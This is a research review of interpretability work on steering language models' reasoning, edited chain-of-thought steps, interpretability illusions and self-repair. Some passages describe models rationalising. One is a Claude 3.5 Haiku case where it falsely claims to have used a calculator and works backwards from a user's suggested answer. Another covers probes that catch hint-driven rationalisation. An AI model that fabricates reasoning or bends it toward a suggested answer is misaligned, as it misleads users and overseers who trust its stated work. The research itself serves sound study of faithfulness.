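Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing. The model feeds its internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and begins to write after several such steps. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) steered such models toward a sentiment, a political position or truthfulness, and compared them with models that reasoned in text. The table shows how often the output took the intended stance at the best steering strength.

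| Target | Llama 3.1 8B, written / wordless | Llama 2 7B, written / wordless |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 46% / 3% | 33% / 14% |
| Politics | 14% / 4% | 25% / 17% |
| Truthfulness | 24.5% / 6.5% | 56% / 36% |

On the political task in Llama 3.1, the strongest steering moved the internal state by about 13 standard deviations in the model that reasons without words and 12 in the one that writes out its reasoning. Probes could also detect the stance from the wordless steps (AUC 0.84 or higher). Yet steering changed the probabilities of the wordless model's first output words only 1–5% as much as it did in the writing model. Huang and Qi attribute this to a gap between wordless reasoning and language. The model's next-word probabilities changed abruptly when it began to write, and much of the steering's effect may have been lost at that point.

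The wordless and writing models had different weights, so training could account for some of the difference. The experiment still shows that an output can resist steering without a written argument against the steered answer. It also fits the idea that written words help carry a steered influence forward, whereas a wordless step leaves only a vector that may not affect the writing stage.

### What a failed flip can show

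Researchers can interpret a failed flip only if they know their push can change answers in that model. Han and colleagues built this check into their puzzle experiments. They steered Qwen3.5-4B toward a different candidate just before it stated its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They had decided in advance to treat a failure here as uninterpretable, so they did not count it against Cox and colleagues' results. Jia and Mu's null result calls for similar caution.

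In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues replaced the model's whole internal state at one layer just before it named a candidate with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. A brief disturbance can therefore change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. If a steering vector stays on, the model never gets to continue undisturbed.

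A comparable check for GPT-OSS-20B would be to steer it while it answers without reasoning. If the vector flipped those answers but not the ones that follow reasoning, the written reasoning probably overruled the steering. If it flipped neither, either the vector was poor or the model held its answer too firmly for steering to change it. Sadeghi and Becker found signs of firmly held answers when they steered models toward "I don't know" on factual questions. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that a model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points on those it repeated at least four times.

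Steering may also fail because the model has no early answer to change. This could explain the failed flips on logical deduction, sports and social judgements, where the probes on GPT-OSS-20B were weak. But a single-token probe can miss an answer, as it did when Boppana and colleagues tried one on DeepSeek-R1. This explanation does not fit anachronisms, where the early answer was readable. There, either the reasoning overruled the steering or the steering never took effect. Ordinary steering also failed on GPT-OSS-20B without any reasoning, which makes the second more likely. Repeating the experiment with a vector that preserves the routing, with and without reasoning, would be a good way to find out.

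## Whether steered runs show what unsteered models do

Steering experiments record what a model writes while researchers alter its internal state, but the answer-first view is about what unsteered models do. Steering may activate processes that are inactive in ordinary runs, in which case a changed answer would overstate the role of the early signal. The model may also compensate for the steering, in which case an unchanged answer would understate that role. The orthogonal control doesn't address either problem, because it shows only that the direction of steering matters.

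The most detailed evidence that a test can change how a model works comes from edits to written steps, not from steering.

### Altered steps in an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model that Cox and colleagues could barely steer, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose sums that the model may be able to do without writing anything, which leaves open whether it uses the steps it writes. For 111 + 435, the model splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5 and then writes:

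111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

It then states the sum twice more before giving the user the answer. The layout varied a little between runs, so the researchers produced 256 chains of thought that shared one layout and differed only in the numbers.

In the first experiment, researchers changed a digit in a number that a step depends on and checked what the model wrote next. After "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =", where 611 replaces 511, a model that uses the written number writes 641, while one that gets the result some other way writes 541. Averaged over five steps, GPT-OSS-20B wrote the result that follows from the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it used the altered number about half the time.

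Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the text. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the correct earlier steps were still in the text and the model could have added the last two numbers again.

In the second experiment, the model continued writing after the altered number. Two people sorted 60 of the continuations into four types, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted all 3,072.

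| What the model does after the alteration | People (60 cases) | Claude (3,072 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carries the error to a wrong sum | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: adds an extra step that leads back to the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: carries the error through the steps, then gives the right sum | 13.3% | 6.0% |

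The 60 cases came from only five additions, so the percentages in that column are rough. The researchers also adjusted Claude's instructions until it matched the two people on 57 of the same 60 cases, so agreement would probably be lower on new cases.

Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. Their example of recovery is weaker evidence for this than it appears. In the 252 + 175 example, they replaced a 100 with 500, and the model wrote "252 + 500 - 325" and got 427. But 325 is 500 − 175, so the model could have chosen it to get back to the original question without knowing the sum.

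The example of override is more convincing. For 148 + 753, the altered steps lead to 601, but the model then writes the correct sum, 901. Nothing in the steps produces 901, so the model must have got it from the question by another route. This corresponds to non-entailment in the steering experiments. It still doesn't show when the model worked out 901, which could have been just before writing it.

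Corrections are ambiguous too, because a model can tell that "112 + 100 = 812" is wrong either from that equation alone or because it conflicts with a sum the model has already computed.

### Holding attention in place

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects an altered number and then stops relying on it. They tested this on the second sum, 511 + 30 = 541.

First, they altered the model's internal state at that number, one layer at a time, and left the text unchanged. Altering layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model write the altered result, while altering earlier or later layers mostly left the original result unchanged. The late alterations probably come after the model has used the number. They attribute the early layers' weak effect to the model checking the number in its first few layers, which lets the later layers adapt.

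They then fixed the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded patterns from 20 other additions, once with an altered step and once without, and imposed them on the 256 problems while the model read an altered step. They could move a pattern from one problem to another because the problems shared a layout.

| Attention while the model reads the altered step | Writes the altered result |
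|---|---|
| Free to adapt | 21.1% |
| Fixed to the pattern from other altered problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to the pattern from unaltered problems | 73.3% |

The 73.3% here is unrelated to the 73.3% of continuations that contained a correction. The middle row is a control. If borrowed patterns simply confused the model, those from altered problems should also have raised the rate, but they lowered it slightly.

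Changing a number in a model's written reasoning can also change where the model reads from, so the edit shows how the model handles a text with a mistake in it, not how much it ordinarily depends on that number. In one example, the model writes 511 and then 541. When 511 is changed to 611, the model still writes 541 about four times in five. When its attention is also fixed to match an ordinary run, it follows the edited number 73.3% of the time. That figure is not a pure measurement of ordinary behaviour either, since fixing the attention is itself an intervention.

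Another of their results suggests that the low rates came largely from the contradiction the edit introduced. The number 511 appears twice in the text, as the result of one sum and the start of the next, and the usual edit changed only the second copy. Changing only the first copy produced the altered result 9.4% of the time, but changing both produced it every time, even though this left the false sum "111 + 400 = 611" in the text. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the sum in the reasoning never altered the final answer, but changing the last two altered it 99.2% of the time. So the model relied heavily on its text when the text was consistent.

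Kang and colleagues interpret the contradictory cases as justification, because the model seems to reconstruct the intermediate result from the original numbers and the final sum. But the model would not need the final sum, since adding 111, 400 and 30 gives 541.

Fixing attention to patterns from unaltered problems generally raised the rate at other steps as well. But when the model had to restate the final sum, both kinds of fixed pattern lowered the rate below its level with free attention, perhaps because the imposed patterns damaged the model. With two other prompts, the model followed alterations to a given step either nearly always or nearly never, as did an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

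Macar and colleagues had a similar problem with sentences written by hand, which affected a model's later reasoning less often than sentences the model had produced itself. They instead sample many continuations from the model and compare those that differ in the relevant respect, so that every text is one the model could have written. Altering a digit is an extreme case of inserting text the model didn't write, since GPT-OSS-20B would hardly ever write 611 after computing 511.

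### What carries over to steering

Kang and colleagues altered reasoning steps and did not steer the model toward an answer, so their figures don't directly measure flip rates. Their results do weaken one argument for the answer-first view. If the answer stays the same after an edit to the reasoning, the model may already have had the answer, or it may have detected the edit and worked around it. Cox and colleagues' removal and wrong-reasoning tests have the same ambiguity, although their instruction-tuned models may be worse at detecting errors than a reasoning model.

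A model could adapt similarly to a steering vector, and this would be harder to measure. A steered model writes different words, so an attention pattern from an unsteered run would not match the new text. Researchers would have to keep the text fixed and steer the model as it processes that text.

Kang and colleagues took a direction that makes models backtrack more, treated it as a signal of doubt, and subtracted it at layer 12 while the model read an altered step. The rate at which the model followed the step rose from 21.1% to 56.6%, and random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between the model's states on altered and unaltered numbers was small and nearly at right angles to the doubt direction. The vector changed the behaviour without matching the change that the alteration itself makes, so the steering result does not establish that the model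 marks altered numbers with doubt. Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

### Pathways that ordinary runs leave unused

An intervention can also produce an effect through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x:

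- hidden units: (x, 0, x)
- output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0, so only unit 3 affects the output.

Now suppose the input is 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher copies in part of the state from a run with input 5, where the units are (5, 0, 5). She copies only the component along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. The two states differ along that direction because of unit 1, but the copy spreads the difference over both units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output matches the input-5 run because the copy switched on unit 2, which no input ever does, so the match doesn't show that the network stores its input along that direction.

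They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed some milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". They copied states between sentences that mention the names in opposite orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Copying the whole state of one MLP layer strengthened the preference by 8%. Copying along a single trained direction in the same layer removed 46.7% of it, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output.

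Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They show that unit 3 in the toy network fails the same test, because copying along its direction gives 1.8 instead of 5 once the part with no effect on the output is removed. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed at most 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift in preference matters even if the prediction stays the same, because several parts of a network usually share a signal. Wu and colleagues' objection to the test is fair, but whether or not "illusion" is the right word, copying along the mixed direction in the toy network sets unit 2 to a value it never has in an ordinary run.

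Methods that search for an effective steering direction seem especially likely to find pathways that the unsteered model doesn't use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) modified language models to include pathways that were inactive on every benchmark prompt, then trained directions to produce a desired output. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways.

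Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a related distortion without planting anything. On a published benchmark, copying a trained direction typically had two to three times the effect of copying the whole state that contains it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the log odds of an answer by 2 and one part moves them by 6, the rest must move them by about −4. In an ordinary run the rest changes too, so the effect of 6 never occurs by itself. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding it for a larger one.

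The steering vectors of Cox and colleagues and of Esakkiraja and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they were computed as a difference of means, which does not use the output. If the "yes" and "no" states have the same average along some direction, as they would for unit 2, the steering vector has no component in that direction.

The size of the steering shift could still make steered runs differ from unsteered ones by activating hidden pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines these broadly, as any unit, direction or sub-circuit that is inactive on natural states but influences behaviour under an intervention. For example, a unit in a later layer might switch on only when the first coordinate of the state exceeds 10. If that coordinate lies between 0 and 4 in ordinary states, the unit stays off. Adding the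 vector (2, 0) at a strength of 8 raises the coordinate by 16 and switches the unit on every time.

Where researchers add the vector also matters. Cox and colleagues took theirs from the colon, where it separates the two answers, but added it at later tokens. The model's ordinary states at those tokens may hardly vary along that direction, in which case the vector could be dormant there.

### Backups that hide a cause

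An intervention can also miss a real cause. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, another attention layer partly compensated by having a larger effect. A researcher who looked only at the output would underestimate what the disabled layer normally does. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was one suggested cause of this compensation.

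Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation across several model families and sizes when they removed single attention heads. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some of the apparent repair to opposition that already exists in the intact model, not to a response to the damage. If one part of the network pushes toward an answer and another always pushes back in proportion, removing the first also removes the push against it. The output then changes by less than the first part's own contribution, even though no backup has become active. In the addition experiments, by contrast, the attention results suggest an active response, since restoring the normal attention pattern largely undid it.

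For answer steering, compensation would make flip rates too low. A vector might reverse an early answer, but later layers could recompute the original from the question, which remains in the context. The early answer could then appear not to matter under steering, even if it matters in ordinary runs.

### Steering at natural size

One way to test whether steering resembles anything an unsteered model does is to compare the change steering makes with the change that occurs naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where an internal edit clearly feeds into the model's own computation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then flipped the model's internal representation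 of that bit, left the written text unchanged, and supplied the next move.

The model applied the move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits in unrelated directions. Changing the next move changed the result to match. An edit that only pushed the model toward a fixed answer could not have this effect, so the model must have been calculating with the edited value.

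They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector that summarises a task from the outputs of selected attention heads. They gave one model examples of turning the present tense into the past, and another examples of translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding the vector made the models favour the right answer again. For comparison, they used the difference between each model's internal states on the shuffled prompt and on one with correct examples.

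| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector compared with the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at that length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after shrinking the vector to natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of copying the natural state at the same layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The effects are reported as shares of the effect of copying the natural state at that layer and every later one. The vector worked only when it was dozens of times larger than the natural change, and copying the natural state at that layer alone had almost no effect.

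In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one (61–67%), while a random vector reached 18%. The Qwen result shows that a steering vector can beat a random control without being specific to its task, which is a reason for caution about the random control that Cox and colleagues used.

These results cover one task and one layer in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose that layer because steering was effective there. The natural change at that layer may be small because the model gathers most of its information about the task from the examples gradually, over later layers. That would explain why copying the natural state at all later layers succeeded. It would also mean that the large vector substituted for a process that normally happens in those layers.

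In answer steering, the size of a push is easy to compare with the natural gap between the average activations for the two answers, because a difference-of-means vector at a strength of 1 equals that gap. Even the weakest push that Cox and colleagues used was twice the gap, and the highest flip rates in the tool-use experiments came at 12 to 30 times the gap.

Larger pushes can be reasonable. Individual states differ from the average, so a push of 1 will not move every "no" state to "yes". A model that has settled on "no" also represents that answer in many layers and at many tokens, so a vector added at one layer may have to be larger to overcome the rest. Still, runs at the lowest strengths most resemble ordinary behaviour, so flips at those strengths are more informative about unsteered models than the higher rates reported for stronger steering.

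### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Proponents of the answer-first view can reply that models also shape their reasoning around an answer without being steered. Researchers at Anthropic found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared three kinds of reasoning using graphs that estimate which internal features (recognisable patterns of activity) contributed to each word the model wrote in an ordinary run.

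In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, so it was apparently guessing.

In the third, the model again had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph traced this number to the user's 4 and to the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented it as the calculated cosine. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account, describes the model as deciding on the final number first and then finding steps that lead to it.

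Two checks support this interpretation. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one, whereas in the square-root problem it computed the correct root whatever the user suggested. Suppressing features is itself an intervention and could have side effects. The second check avoids that problem because it changes only the prompt.

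The invented cosine closely resembles confabulation in the steered runs. Without any steering, the model wrote a false premise because a particular answer follows from it. This makes Cox's suggestion that steered models plan their premises more plausible.

The evidence has other limits. The researchers call the example somewhat artificial, and they chose their case studies from prompts where the method gave a clear picture. Their graphs can miss parts of the computation and do not show why the model used the user's answer or how often models do this.

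The more important difference is that the user supplied the target answer, 4, just as researchers supply the answer in a steering experiment. On the answer-first view, models defend answers they reached by themselves, but in the cosine problem the model had no answer of its own to defend.

### Predicting rationalisation before it is written

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied hints on a larger scale. They gave four sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint, to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking one option as correct, or an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have chosen that option. They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its own answer, and aligned if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They excluded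 responses that a keyword filter flagged for mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

Probes on the models' internal states before the first word of reasoning predicted motivated responses, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 across models, question sets and types of hint. These probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model given the full reasoning, when the task was only to tell motivated responses from aligned ones. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, although a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

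Something that predicts the rationalisation is therefore present before the text, as one would expect if the model adopts the hinted answer and then argues for it. But the probe could be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision, since a model that is unsure of a question is presumably more likely to accept a hint. The AUCs are also far below the near-perfect scores that Cox and colleagues got on anachronisms, so on many questions the outcome may still be open when the reasoning begins.

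Another probe was used to predict which option the hint had favoured. In Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, it was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could look it up again at any point. This pattern fits a model that uses the hint at the start and end of its reasoning better than one that holds a fixed answer throughout. However, the probe examined only one token at a time, and the middle tokens may just have carried information about the step the model was writing.

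The researchers did not test whether the signals their probes found cause the rationalisation, and they propose steering as the next step. Steering would bring back the problems of size and side effects, but researchers would have unsteered responses of the same kind for comparison. They could check whether steering away from the hinted answer produces the reasoning that the model writes without the hint. If the steered reasoning differs, for example by containing errors that the unhinted reasoning does not, the vector is doing something other than cancelling the hint.

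A similar comparison is possible for answers that come from the model itself. Rewording a question or reordering its options sometimes changes a model's answer, and a probe could show whether the early signal changes too. Researchers could then compare the model's reasoning on the two versions of the question with reasoning steered from one answer to the other. If the unsteered model also changes the facts it states to suit its new answer, the steered confabulations would reflect something the model does without steering.
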